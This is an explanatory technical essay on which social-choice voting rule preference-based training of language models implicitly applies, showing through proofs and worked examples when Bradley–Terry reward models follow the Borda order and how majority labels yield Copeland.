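# Which voting rule does preference-based training of language models apply?

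## Voting rules and preference-based training

Preference-based training is a family of methods for adjusting a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. An annotator, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training on many such judgments makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response that annotators pick. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the main strategy leading AI companies use to make their pretrained models more capable and easier to control.

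Annotators often disagree, and the usual statistical interpretation treats their differences as noise around a single correct judgment. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, argue that this interpretation hides the fact that a procedure giving each response one score has to favour some views over others when annotators' views conflict. Such a procedure is therefore a method of collective choice, like an election with the responses as candidates.

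Social choice theory is the mathematical study of methods for turning individual preferences into a collective choice. One of its basic results is that different methods can elect different winners from the same ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, X, Y and Z. Four voters rank them X, Y, Z; four rank them X, Z, Y; nine rank them Y, Z, X; four rank them Z, X, Y; and two rank them Z, Y, X. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, so Z wins with 25 points against 24 for Y and 20 for X. Instant-runoff voting eliminates Z, which has the fewest first places, and X then beats Y by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options head to head and, when the majorities form a cycle as they do here, discards the narrowest one. That is X's majority over Y, so Y wins.

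Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, every voting rule except dictatorship violates at least one of three reasonable conditions: it must produce a consistent social ranking from any set of individual rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank each pair of options using only how people rank that pair. Non-dictatorial rules differ in which of these conditions they violate.

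A voting rule in this broad sense is any function from people's preferences to an outcome. Training on comparisons therefore applies a voting rule, even if its designers didn't choose it or it has no name. Several researchers have tried to identify the rule and reached different answers.

### The training pipeline

RLHF usually starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. This model is called the reference policy, where a "policy" is a model viewed as a probability distribution over the responses to a prompt. For each prompt, developers sample two or more responses from the reference policy. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's 2022 account of its procedure, in which annotators ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine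 contains 36.

Annotators then compare the candidate responses. The dataset records each comparison as a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response. In a variant called constitutional AI, a language model makes the comparisons using a written list of principles. In both cases, the reward model trained on these comparisons normally receives no information about who made each judgment, so judgments from people with quite different views all count as evidence about the same quantity.

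The reward model is a function r that gives each response one number. Developers fit it to the comparisons by way of the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how rewards translate into choices:

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here y ≻ y′ means that an annotator prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The probability that one response wins depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Responses with equal rewards each win half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and by 3, about 95%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that maximise the probability of the recorded comparisons, which is equivalent to minimising the sum of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. In practice r is a neural network that takes the prompt and response as input, so it can score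 responses that no annotator has seen.

Last comes the training of the policy itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model π to maximise

average of r(y) over responses drawn from π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference policy and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The KL weight β sets the price of moving. If the optimisation succeeds completely, each response ends up with a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), so a smaller β moves the model further toward high-reward responses. (Halpern and colleagues use the letter the other way round: their β is the inverse of this one.)

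Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, merges the last two steps. It trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling from the policy during training.

### The preference matrix and a three-response example

Most of the theory starts from the preference matrix P. For each pair of candidate responses a and b, the entry P(a ≻ b) is the share of annotators who prefer a to b. If there are no ties, P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1. The majority margin, M(a, b) = P(a ≻ b) − P(b ≻ a), is positive when a majority prefers a.

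A small example distinguishes the main voting rules. Five annotators rank three responses to one prompt, A, B and C. Two rank them A, C, B and three rank them B, A, C. The pattern comes from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025), which uses the colours red, blue and green for A, B and C. Each row of the table gives the share of annotators who prefer that response to the one at the head of the column, followed by two summary figures.

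| Response | over A | over B | over C | Average win rate | Majority wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0 |

The matrix contains less information than the five ballots. An entry of 0.6 could mean that three in five annotators always prefer B to A, or that every annotator picks B 60% of the time. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) group both situations under "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but does not reach the reward model. A procedure that uses only P treats both situations the same way. It also cannot reproduce a rule such as instant runoff, which depends on how many voters rank each option first.

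No set of rewards can reproduce this matrix under the Bradley–Terry model. A majority prefers B to A, so B would need a higher reward than A. The model would then predict that B beats C more often than A does, but B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C every time. The fitted rewards can therefore only approximate the matrix, and the voting rule describes how the fit balances the errors across entries.

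When preferences do fit the model, the response with the highest reward beats every other response by majority, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) explains. It also has the highest average win rate, because a higher reward means a better chance against any given opponent. The choice of voting rule therefore matters only for preferences that the model cannot represent.

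### Four ways to pick from the matrix

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each other candidate:

P(a ≻ b) > 1/2 for every other candidate b

In the example, B is the Condorcet winner because it beats A and C each by three votes to two. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

A Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response in pairwise majority votes, may not exist. Majorities can form a Condorcet cycle, preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. This happens with three annotators if one ranks the responses a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the third c, a, b, since each of those preferences then has two votes out of three. No reward function r can represent a cycle, because it would need r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). If there are no ties, the lack of a Condorcet winner implies a cycle. But a cycle can also exist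 when there is a Condorcet winner, because a fourth response can beat all three responses in the cycle.

The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn candidate:

Borda(y) = average of P(y ≻ y′) over candidates y′ drawn from D

where D is the comparison distribution, the distribution from which the compared responses come. With D uniform this gives the same order as the points system described earlier. In the example A collects 7 points, B 6 and C 2. Division by 10, the number of contests each response enters (five annotators times two opponents), gives the average win rates in the table. Some definitions let a response meet itself and count that meeting as half a win. The scores then become about 0.63, 0.57 and 0.30, in the same order. A wins on Borda because of C: all five annotators put A above C, while only three put B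 above C, and this outweighs A's loss to B.

The Copeland score is the number of other candidates that a response beats by majority:

Copeland(y) = number of candidates y′ with P(y ≻ y′) > 1/2

A victory by one vote counts as much as a unanimous one. B has a Copeland score of 2, A of 1 and C of 0. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate, so it always has the top score. In a three-way cycle all the scores are equal, and the rule needs a way to break the tie.

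The maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses rather than a single response. It is a distribution p that no other distribution beats on average:

sum over a and b of p(a) · M(a, b) · q(b) ≥ 0 for every distribution q

A maximal lottery is an optimal way to randomise, or a Nash equilibrium strategy, in a two-player game. Each player names a response, and the player whose response more people prefer collects the majority margin from the other. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this lottery the minimax winner, and others call it the von Neumann winner. A maximal lottery always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it receives all the probability, so the lottery in the running example always picks B. In the symmetric cycle, each response gets one third of the probability.

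A cycle with unequal margins produces a maximal lottery with unequal probabilities. In the 23 ballots, X beats Y by one vote, Y beats Z by three, and Z beats X by seven. The maximal lottery gives X a probability of 3/11, Y 7/11 and Z 1/11. Against an opponent who always picks Y, it wins by one vote with probability 3/11 and loses by three with probability 1/11, so its expected margin is zero. The same holds against an opponent who always picks X or always picks Z.

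### What it means to implement a rule

Xiao and colleagues make the idea of an implicit rule precise. A voting rule takes in preferences and returns a ranking. Reward modelling takes in comparisons and returns rewards, and the rewards put the responses in order. Training implements a rule if the two orders always agree, so that for any two responses y and y′

r(y) > r(y′) exactly when score(y) > score(y′)

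where the score is the one that the rule uses, such as Borda or Copeland.

Under this definition, the rewards may be any increasing function of the scores. The definition must also hold for every preference matrix that the claim covers. Ranking A first in the running example does not prove that a reward model implements Borda, since other rules also pick A, but it does prove that the model does not implement Copeland.

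The definition also concerns the best possible fit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove their result for infinite data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward function that can give any response any value. They add a small penalty on large rewards so that a single best fit always exists. A real training run has finite data and a neural network that must give similar responses similar scores, so whether a theorem about the ideal fit holds for a real run is partly an empirical question.

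In the ideal setting, the voting rule depends on several choices that look technical. One is the loss function, the quantity that fitting minimises. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs alternatives to the Bradley–Terry loss whose optima correspond to other voting rules. Another is which pairs the dataset contains, which affects the fitted rewards when preferences are cyclic (*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

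### Three senses of "winner"

Researchers who ask which response wins may be asking about the response with the highest reward, the full ranking of the candidates, or the distribution from which the trained model samples its answers.

A condition on which response a voting rule ranks first need not constrain the rest of the ranking. Condorcet consistency fixes only first place, so a rule could satisfy it and still put the remaining responses in an order that most annotators would reject. Two rules can also pick different winners but agree on lower places. In the example, Borda ranks the responses A, B, C and Copeland ranks them B, A, C, so both put C last. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), by Dai and Fleisig, warns against applying results about single-winner elections directly to preference models, which score responses instead of electing one.

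The sampling distribution depends on the reference policy as well as on the rewards. Suppose the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.6 and C 0.1. A Bradley–Terry fit to the example, with every pair compared equally often, puts A's reward about 0.3 above B's and B's about 1.2 above C's. With β = 1, the fully optimised policy produces A about 39% of the time, B 58% and C 3%, so users still see B most often even though A has the highest reward. With β = 0.1, it produces A about 91% of the time. At every value of β, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one follows the reward order, a point Halpern and colleagues make about Borda. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) concludes that RLHF always returns the response with the highest Borda score when there is no penalty for departing from the reference policy.

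Xiao and colleagues argue that the distribution matters most to developers of generative models. In their example, three of five voters prefer one response and two prefer the other. A model that produces only the majority's choice reflects only the first group, while a model that samples the responses 60% and 40% of the time reflects both. A correct ranking of the responses is compatible with either model. The maximal lottery matches only the first model, because it puts all its weight on the majority's choice here and randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner or when there are ties.

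### The competing answers

According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, the implicit rule is Borda, since the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score under the idealised conditions described above. Swamy and colleagues write that approaches which train a reward model, or implicitly assume one as DPO does, "are akin to computing Copeland Winners." Xiao and colleagues say that standard reward modelling follows Borda in general, but that its ranking matches Copeland's when each pair of responses has exactly one label, or when developers replace a pair's multiple labels with the majority label before fitting.

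Part of the conflict comes from inconsistent use of the term "Copeland". Swamy and colleagues describe a Copeland winner as the option that beats the largest number of others, but their formula adds up majority margins. In their example, every margin is 1, 0 or −1, so the sum equals wins minus losses. This does not hold for fractional margins. In the running example, the sums are 0.8 for A, 0.4 for B and −1.2 for C, which is the Borda order. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook, gives "soft Copeland score" as another name for the Borda score.

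The practical disagreement is about labels, because how they are recorded determines whether training favours A, which no annotator ranks last, or B, which three annotators rank first and two rank last. If the training data preserve the split between annotators, with 60% preferring B to A and 100% preferring A to C, the theorem of Siththaranjan and colleagues applies and A comes first. If the data record only the majority winner of each comparison, B comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments record only the winner.

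## Why a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by Borda score

The Borda result of Siththaranjan and colleagues follows from a property of the logistic loss. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Predicted win rates rise with reward, so ranking responses by reward ranks them by actual win rate, which is the Borda order.

The theorem covers a finite set of candidates in which every pair is equally likely to appear in the data. If r minimises the average logistic loss, then for any two responses y and y′

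r(y) > r(y′) exactly when Borda(y) > Borda(y′)

### The proof

Consider a single pair first. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y to z, and let t be the reward difference r(y) − r(z). The pair contributes

−p log σ(t) − (1 − p) log σ(−t)

to the loss. The slope of this expression in t is σ(t) − p, the predicted share minus the actual share. With only two responses, the fit can bring the slope to zero by setting σ(t) = p, and the prediction is exact.

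With three or more responses, raising r(y) changes the prediction for all of y's comparisons at once, so their slopes add up. At the minimum the total slope is zero for every response y:

sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z)

The left side is y's predicted win total, and the right side is its actual win total. The model's predictions can be wrong for every pair, but the errors across all pairs that include a given response must sum to zero.

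It remains to show that a higher total means a higher reward. The sums for two responses run over slightly different opponents, because no response meets itself. Adding 1/2 to both sides fixes this, since σ(0) = 1/2 is what the model would predict for a response against its own copy. The left side then becomes F(r(y)), where

F(t) = sum over all candidates z of σ(t − r(z))

F is the same function for every response, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. So the response with the larger actual win total has the larger reward, which proves the theorem.

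This last step fails if the curve that turns rewards into probabilities has flat stretches. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) studies a version of the model that allows them, in which two responses can have different rewards but the same predicted win rates. It recommends ranking responses by average predicted win rate instead of by reward.

The proof does not assume that annotators' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Aggregation* lists this assumption as a condition for the Borda result and says that without it the training objective matches no clean voting rule, but the condition is unnecessary. The theorem is informative only when the model is wrong.

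The theorem establishes only the order of the responses, so it does not support the same chapter's claim that training raises each response's probability in proportion to its Borda score. In the running example with β = 1, full optimisation multiplies the probabilities of A, B and C by factors in the ratio 1.36 : 1 : 0.29, while their Borda scores (average win rates) are in the ratio 1.17 : 1 : 0.33.

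### Adding a penalty on large rewards

Sometimes no best fit exists. If all five annotators ranked C last, lowering C's reward would always reduce the loss further, so the reward would fall without limit. A best fit is guaranteed if, however the candidates are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. Lester Ford published this condition in 1957, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give it in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. The running example meets the condition because two annotators prefer C to B.

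The L2 penalty that Siththaranjan and colleagues add, (λ/2) times the sum of squared rewards, covers the remaining cases. The condition for a minimum, up to a constant that can be absorbed into λ, becomes

λ r(y) + sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum over z ≠ y of P(y ≻ z)

The predicted and actual totals no longer match exactly. But the left side, with the extra 1/2, is still the same strictly increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the order of the responses doesn't change. The penalty only moves the rewards closer together. With λ = 0.1 in the running example, A's lead over B shrinks from 0.31 to 0.26 and B's lead over C from 1.24 to 1.04.

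The penalty also fixes the overall level of the rewards, which the logistic loss leaves open: the best rewards now average zero.

This result concerns a penalty on the rewards themselves. The proof does not extend to weight decay, which penalises the network's parameters and which Siththaranjan and colleagues used when training language-model reward models.

### The fitted rewards in the running example

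Fix B's reward at 0. The conditions for A and C are then

σ(r(A)) + σ(r(A) − r(C)) = 0.4 + 1.0

σ(r(C)) + σ(r(C) − r(A)) = 0.4 + 0.0

and the solution is about 0.31 for A and −1.24 for C. The condition for B holds automatically.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 58% |
| A over C | 100% | 82% |
| B over C | 60% | 78% |

The model predicts that most annotators prefer A to B, but most actually prefer B. It overestimates A's support against B and underestimates A's support against C. With three responses, each takes part in only two comparisons, and its two errors must cancel. All the errors therefore have the same size, here about 18 percentage points.

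Different electorates can therefore produce identical rewards. Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C and one ranks them C, B, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 80% prefer B to C, which makes A the Condorcet winner. The Borda points for A, B and C are still 7, 6 and 2, so the fitted rewards are the same as in the running example, where B is the Condorcet winner. The Condorcet winner therefore can't be identified from the rewards alone.

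Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation. The candidates were numbers between 0 and 1, and the judgments depended on a fair coin flip that the learner could not observe. A candidate a below 0.8 had utility a. A candidate at or above 0.8 had utility 2a on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected utility was still a. The Borda score drops from 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because the high candidates lose to almost all the others when their utility is 0. The learned rewards closely followed the Borda score rather than expected utility.

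### Where the result comes from

Halpern and colleagues trace the equality of predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on ranking chess players in the late 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered his model in 1952 without knowing of his work. Ford restated the equality in 1957, Henry Daniels in 1969 and Thomas Jech in 1983. All of them assumed that the model was true and that only chance made the results uneven.

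Jech saw the equality as a reason to use the method. He argued, according to a summary quoted by Hamilton and colleagues, that it makes little sense to tell a team that, judging only by its results, it should have won more games than it did. Hamilton and colleagues find this argument appealing but reply that it doesn't account for the bias a small number of games can introduce.

The connection to voting came later. Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009), in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, stated the theorem in the form that Halpern and colleagues consider closest to their own. Arun Rajkumar and Shivani Agarwal explored similar results in 2014, and Siththaranjan and colleagues credit them. The 2023 theorem added a setting in which the shares in P result from lasting disagreement among annotators or from other hidden context. A result about estimating strength therefore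 became one about whose preferences count. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* contains a later version of the proof, and Maura-Rivero and colleagues have also published one.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses five premises:

- The loss is logistic. This is why each pair's slope is simply the predicted share minus the actual share.
- The labels keep the split of opinion. With majority-vote labels, the ranking follows majority wins instead.
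- Both responses in a pair come independently from one distribution D. In the version by Halpern and colleagues, the pair (y, z) has weight D(y) · D(z). The factor D(y) appears in every term of y's condition and cancels, which leaves an average over the same pool of opponents for every response. D need not be uniform, because the Borda score averages over the same D. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which uses the theorem for leaderboards of AI models, proves it for equal numbers of comparisons per pair and warns that it may fail when the numbers differ.
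- Each response has a free reward, which a neural network cannot fully provide.
- The data are unlimited.

The last premise can be relaxed, because on a finite dataset the best fit still predicts as many wins for each response as it had in the data, as long as Ford's condition holds. If every pair has the same number of labels, the rewards therefore rank the responses exactly by observed Borda score. More data only brings the observed scores closer to those of the population. In the running example, with 30 labels per pair from randomly drawn annotators, sampling error would put B above A about one time in seven.

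The remaining question about the first premise is how much depends on the logistic curve.

### Other losses

One alternative fits reward differences to majority margins by least squares. It minimises the sum over pairs of

(r(a) − r(b) − M(a, b))²

Setting the slope to zero, and choosing rewards that average zero, gives

r(y) = (1/n) × sum over z ≠ y of M(y, z)

for n candidates. The reward is a response's total margin divided by n, which is a linear function of its Borda score. This loss therefore follows Borda more tightly than the logistic loss does, since it reproduces the spacing of the scores as well as their order. The rewards in the running example are 0.27, 0.13 and −0.40. Developers need not compute the margins first: coding each label as +1 or −1 and fitting the labels directly gives the same rewards.

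When opinion is almost evenly divided, the logistic fit is nearly a least-squares fit too, because σ(t) is close to 1/2 + t/4 for small t. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) uses this approximation to solve a three-response example by hand, with log-odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for a small ε. With C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 8ε/3 for A and 10ε/3 for B. At ε = 0.1, A beats each of the other two with 52.5% of the vote, but B gets the highest reward because 62% prefer it to C. The reward model can therefore depart from majority rule even without lopsided votes like the unanimous one in the running example.

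The probit loss comes from the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which replaces σ with the cumulative distribution function Φ of the normal distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits. But the slope of the probit loss for one pair is

[φ(t) / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t)))] × (Φ(t) − p)

where φ is the normal density. For the logistic curve the factor in square brackets equals 1, because the derivative of σ is σ(1 − σ). For the normal curve it is about 1.6 at t = 0 and grows as t moves away from zero. Errors on pairs that the model expects to be one-sided therefore count for more, and the plain win totals no longer have to match.

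Replacing the logistic loss with the probit loss usually changes the rewards without changing their order, but it can decide a close contest. Suppose 50 annotators rank A, B and C. Thirty rank them B, A, C, eleven rank them A, B, C, and nine rank them A, C, B. B has 71 Borda points and A has 70. Suppose also that A and B start with equal rewards, and that C's reward is set so that the model predicts 91% for each of them against C, the average of their actual 100% and 82%. The model then predicts 50% for A against B, which is 10 percentage points too high, and its prediction for A against C is 9 percentage points too low. The logistic loss weights these errors equally, so A's reward should fall, putting B first. The probit loss gives the error against C about 1.24 times the weight of the error against B, enough to outweigh it, so A's reward should rise, putting A first.

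Hamilton and colleagues report a 1963 result by Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber that the logistic curve is the only one that makes the fit depend on win totals alone. Suppose we reverse one of A's wins over B, one of B's wins over C and one of C's wins over A. Every response still has the same number of wins. If win totals contain all the information about the rewards, the original and altered results must be equally informative about them. This is possible only if the log-odds around every such loop add up to zero, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model.

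The table compares five losses on the running example, with B's reward set to 0. The second column gives the loss for a single label, where t is the preferred response's reward minus the other response's reward.

| Loss | Formula | A | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log σ(t) | 0.31 | −1.24 | A, B, C |
| Squared | (t − 1)² | 0.13 | −0.53 | A, B, C |
| Probit | −log Φ(t) | 0.22 | −0.75 | A, B, C |
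| Exponential | exp(−t) | 0.22 | −0.63 | A, B, C |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − t) | 0 | −1 | A and B tied, then C |

An and colleagues classify the exponential and hinge losses as "Borda-like scoring". That description is loose because the hinge loss does not separate A from B here, and the exponential loss, like the probit loss, ranks A first for the 50 annotators although B has the higher Borda score. Of the five losses, only the logistic and squared losses give the Borda order for every preference matrix.

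### Counting misordered pairs

All five losses in the table depend on how far apart the rewards are. A loss could instead be 1 whenever the preferred response has the lower reward, and 0 otherwise. Minimising the total gives Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual comparisons.

The five annotators in the running example make 15 comparisons. The ranking B, A, C disagrees with 4 of them: two annotators prefer A to B and two prefer C to B. The Borda ranking A, B, C disagrees with 5, and the other four rankings disagree with between 6 and 11. Kemeny's rule therefore puts B first. The unanimous preference for A over C does not help A against B under this rule, because both leading rankings place A above C. Under the logistic loss, that preference raises A's reward above B's.

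Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. If a ranking placed it lower, moving it to the top would reverse only its comparisons with the responses above it, and a majority would favour each of those changes. In a three-way cycle with unequal margins, the rule overrides the narrowest majority. For the 23 ballots with X, Y and Z, this gives the ranking Y, Z, X.

The preference matrix P contains enough information to compute Kemeny's rule, as well as Borda's and Copeland's. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that among scoring rules, which award fixed points for each place on a ballot, only Borda can be computed from P. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses b, a, c and another ranks them c, a, b. Every pair is split evenly, as it would be if the ballots were a, b, c and c, b, a. P is therefore the same in both cases, but a rule that awarded 3, 1 and 0 points would place a last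 in the first case and b last in the second. Since both Borda and Kemeny can be computed from comparison data, the loss determines which of the two training applies.

Kemeny's rule is impractical for gradient-based training because it optimizes a count. A small change in the rewards usually doesn't change the count, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement.

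### Differential Voting

An and colleagues propose smooth substitutes for such counts. Their Soft Kemeny loss for a label is

σ(−t/τ)

where t is again the lead of the preferred response. The loss is near 0 when the preferred response is clearly ahead and near 1 when it is clearly behind, and a smaller temperature τ makes the change between them more abrupt. The Soft Copeland loss is

−tanh(k(σ(t/τ) − 1/2)) + (λ/2)t²

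where k sets how quickly the first term levels off and the second term keeps the rewards finite.

The results for Soft Kemeny support its name, because the average loss approaches the share of misordered comparisons as τ approaches zero. If the best-fitting models converge to a limit without ties as τ shrinks, that limit has a Kemeny ranking, or the closest to one that the model can represent. The theorem is useful only if the rewards are bounded. If each response has its own unconstrained reward, dividing τ by ten has the same effect as multiplying all the rewards by ten, so the loss keeps falling as the rewards grow and no finite best fit exists.

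The case for Soft Copeland is weaker. One theorem shows that for a single pair in isolation, the best reward difference favours the majority's choice. The same paper proves that the logistic loss also has this property, but that loss ranks three or more responses by Borda score. The property therefore cannot show that a loss implements Copeland. A second theorem shows that a response's score, computed from given rewards, approaches the number of responses with lower rewards minus the number with higher ones. This is true of any reward function without ties, and it does not establish which rewards minimise the loss.

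The formula seems to match Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. As k grows, the first term approaches −1 for a correctly ordered comparison and +1 for a misordered one. Its average therefore approaches twice the share of misordered comparisons, minus 1, which is Kemeny's objective. The penalty does not change this, because shrinking all the rewards makes it negligible without altering their order. On the 23 ballots, Copeland would declare a three-way tie, while the limiting Soft Copeland loss would rank the responses Y, Z, X. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules both elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so tests limited to that case cannot distinguish them.

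An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over 5, 7 or 9 alternatives, where each alternative had its own freely adjustable reward. Some preferences were transitive, some nearly tied and some cyclic. Soft Copeland recovered the Copeland winner when the majority structure was stable, and Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss. In a second experiment, which mixed several hidden contexts, Soft Kemeny always picked the Condorcet winner, which the logistic loss often missed.

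For cyclic and mixed preferences, these results agree with the theory. But the paper also reports that the ranking learned with the logistic loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking when preferences were transitive. If win probabilities rise with the difference in utility, as they do in standard models of transitive choice, the Borda and Kemeny rankings are the same, and a fully optimised logistic fit to enough data would recover that ranking. The gap more likely reflects sampling noise or incomplete optimisation than a difference between voting rules, and the same causes may have enlarged the gaps for cyclic and mixed preferences.

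None of the experiments trained a language model, and a bounded loss could cause a further problem there. The slope of Soft Kemeny shrinks as the reward difference grows in either direction, so a comparison the model gets badly wrong has almost as little influence as one it gets clearly right. The logistic loss keeps a slope close to 1 on badly misordered comparisons, so it continues to correct them. An and colleagues do not say whether training would reach the optima their theorems describe.

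## Majority labels, single labels and the case for Copeland

Developers can change the voting rule without replacing the logistic loss by changing what the labels record. In the running example, training on all five judgments for every pair puts A first, while training on one majority label per pair puts B first.

### Copeland RLHF

Xiao and colleagues give the name Copeland RLHF to training on majority labels. Developers collect several judgments on each pair, keep only the majority's choice, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to the result. The loss is the sum over all pairs of

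−log σ(r(majority's choice) − r(other response))

Its effect follows from the Borda identity, which says that each response's predicted wins equal its recorded wins at the best fit. If every share above one half becomes 1 and every share below one half becomes 0, the identity reads

sum over z ≠ y of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = number of responses that y beats by majority

The right side is y's Copeland score. Adding 1/2 to the left side, as in the Borda proof, again makes it the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so the rewards follow the Copeland order. In the running example, B has two recorded wins, A has one and C has none.

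Xiao and colleagues derive both rules from a single lemma. If each pair of responses has two weights, one for each direction, and these add up to the same total for every pair, then the rewards rank responses by the sum of their weights. Using vote counts as weights produces Borda, while giving the majority winner one and the loser zero produces Copeland. With majority labels, a tied pair would supply no label, so its total would be zero and the lemma would not apply. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by assuming an odd number of annotators or breaking ties arbitrarily. Recording half a win for each response would also work.

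Their case for majority labels rests on conditions that the ordinary fit violates. One, majority consistency, requires the rule to put a response first if more than half of the annotators rank it first. Another, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the ranking formed by the majority preferences when they form one. In the running example, three of five annotators rank B first, and the majorities form the ranking B, A, C. The ordinary fit puts A first, so it violates both conditions as well as Condorcet consistency.

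Majority labels satisfy all three. If each annotator has a complete ranking, they also satisfy Pareto optimality, which requires that a response rank above another if everyone prefers it. If everyone ranks y above z, then y beats every response that z beats, and y also beats z, so y has a higher Copeland score.

According to Xiao and colleagues, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) had already studied this loss for reward functions that are linear in their parameters. For those functions, the loss guarantees pairwise majority consistency but none of the other conditions. The Copeland result requires that each response's reward can be set independently.

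### Consistent labels and runaway rewards

The majority labels in the running example are B over A, A over C and B over C. They all agree with the ranking B, A, C, so no finite set of rewards minimizes the loss. Raising B's reward further above A's, and A's further above C's, always lowers the loss.

The problem arises whenever there is a Condorcet winner, because under majority labels that response never loses a comparison, so Ford's condition for a finite best fit fails. Xiao and colleagues prove their lemma by setting the slope of the loss to zero, which requires a finite best fit. Their proof therefore does not cover any case to which Condorcet consistency applies.

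Adding an L2 penalty on the rewards makes the best fit finite again, and the conclusion then holds. The proof is the same as for the penalised Borda result, with zeros and ones in place of the shares. The rewards for B, A and C are 1.76, 0 and −1.76 with λ = 0.1, and 3.39, 0 and −3.39 with λ = 0.01.

A penalty isn't necessary if training stops at some point. Suppose gradient descent starts from equal rewards and takes very small steps. Whenever two responses have the same reward, the reward of the one with more recorded wins rises faster, so the ranking follows Copeland throughout training even though the rewards never converge.

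The size of the rewards then depends on the penalty or the stopping time, not on how many annotators agreed, because a three-to-two majority and a unanimous one produce the same label. The reference policy used earlier gives A a probability of 0.3, B 0.6 and C 0.1. With that policy and a KL weight of 1, rewards fitted to the split labels give B a probability of 58%, while rewards fitted to the majority labels give it 92% with λ = 0.1 and 98% with λ = 0.01.

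Majority labels can also remove the training signal. In the 23 ballots with options X, Y and Z, each option wins one majority contest and loses one. The best fit gives all three the same reward, so the policy stays at the reference policy for that prompt. Training on the split labels would have ranked them Z, Y, X.

### One label per pair

In the first version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues also claim that ordinary RLHF already satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency in practice. They argue that developers usually pay for only one annotator per comparison, because a second would double the annotation budget. With one label per pair, every recorded share is 0 or 1, so the ordinary loss is identical to the majority-label loss. They offer this as an explanation for why RLHF works well despite the Borda result.

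With the repair for runaway rewards, the theorem holds for the labels in the dataset. But when each pair has only one label, the majority label is one annotator's opinion, so the winner in the dataset may differ from the winner in the population. Suppose developers collect one label for each pair in the running example, choosing an annotator at random each time. There are four possible datasets.

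| Labels collected | Probability | Reward order |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, A over C, B over C | 24% | A, B, C |
| A over B, A over C, C over B | 16% | A, C, B |
| B over A, A over C, B over C | 36% | B, A, C |
| B over A, A over C, C over B | 24% | three-way tie |

A comes first in 40% of datasets and B, the population's Condorcet winner, in 36%. The remaining 24% contain a cycle, although the population's majorities do not. In those datasets, A and C receive the same reward even though all five annotators prefer A to C. Xiao and colleagues also use a cycle to show that single labels do not guarantee Pareto optimality.

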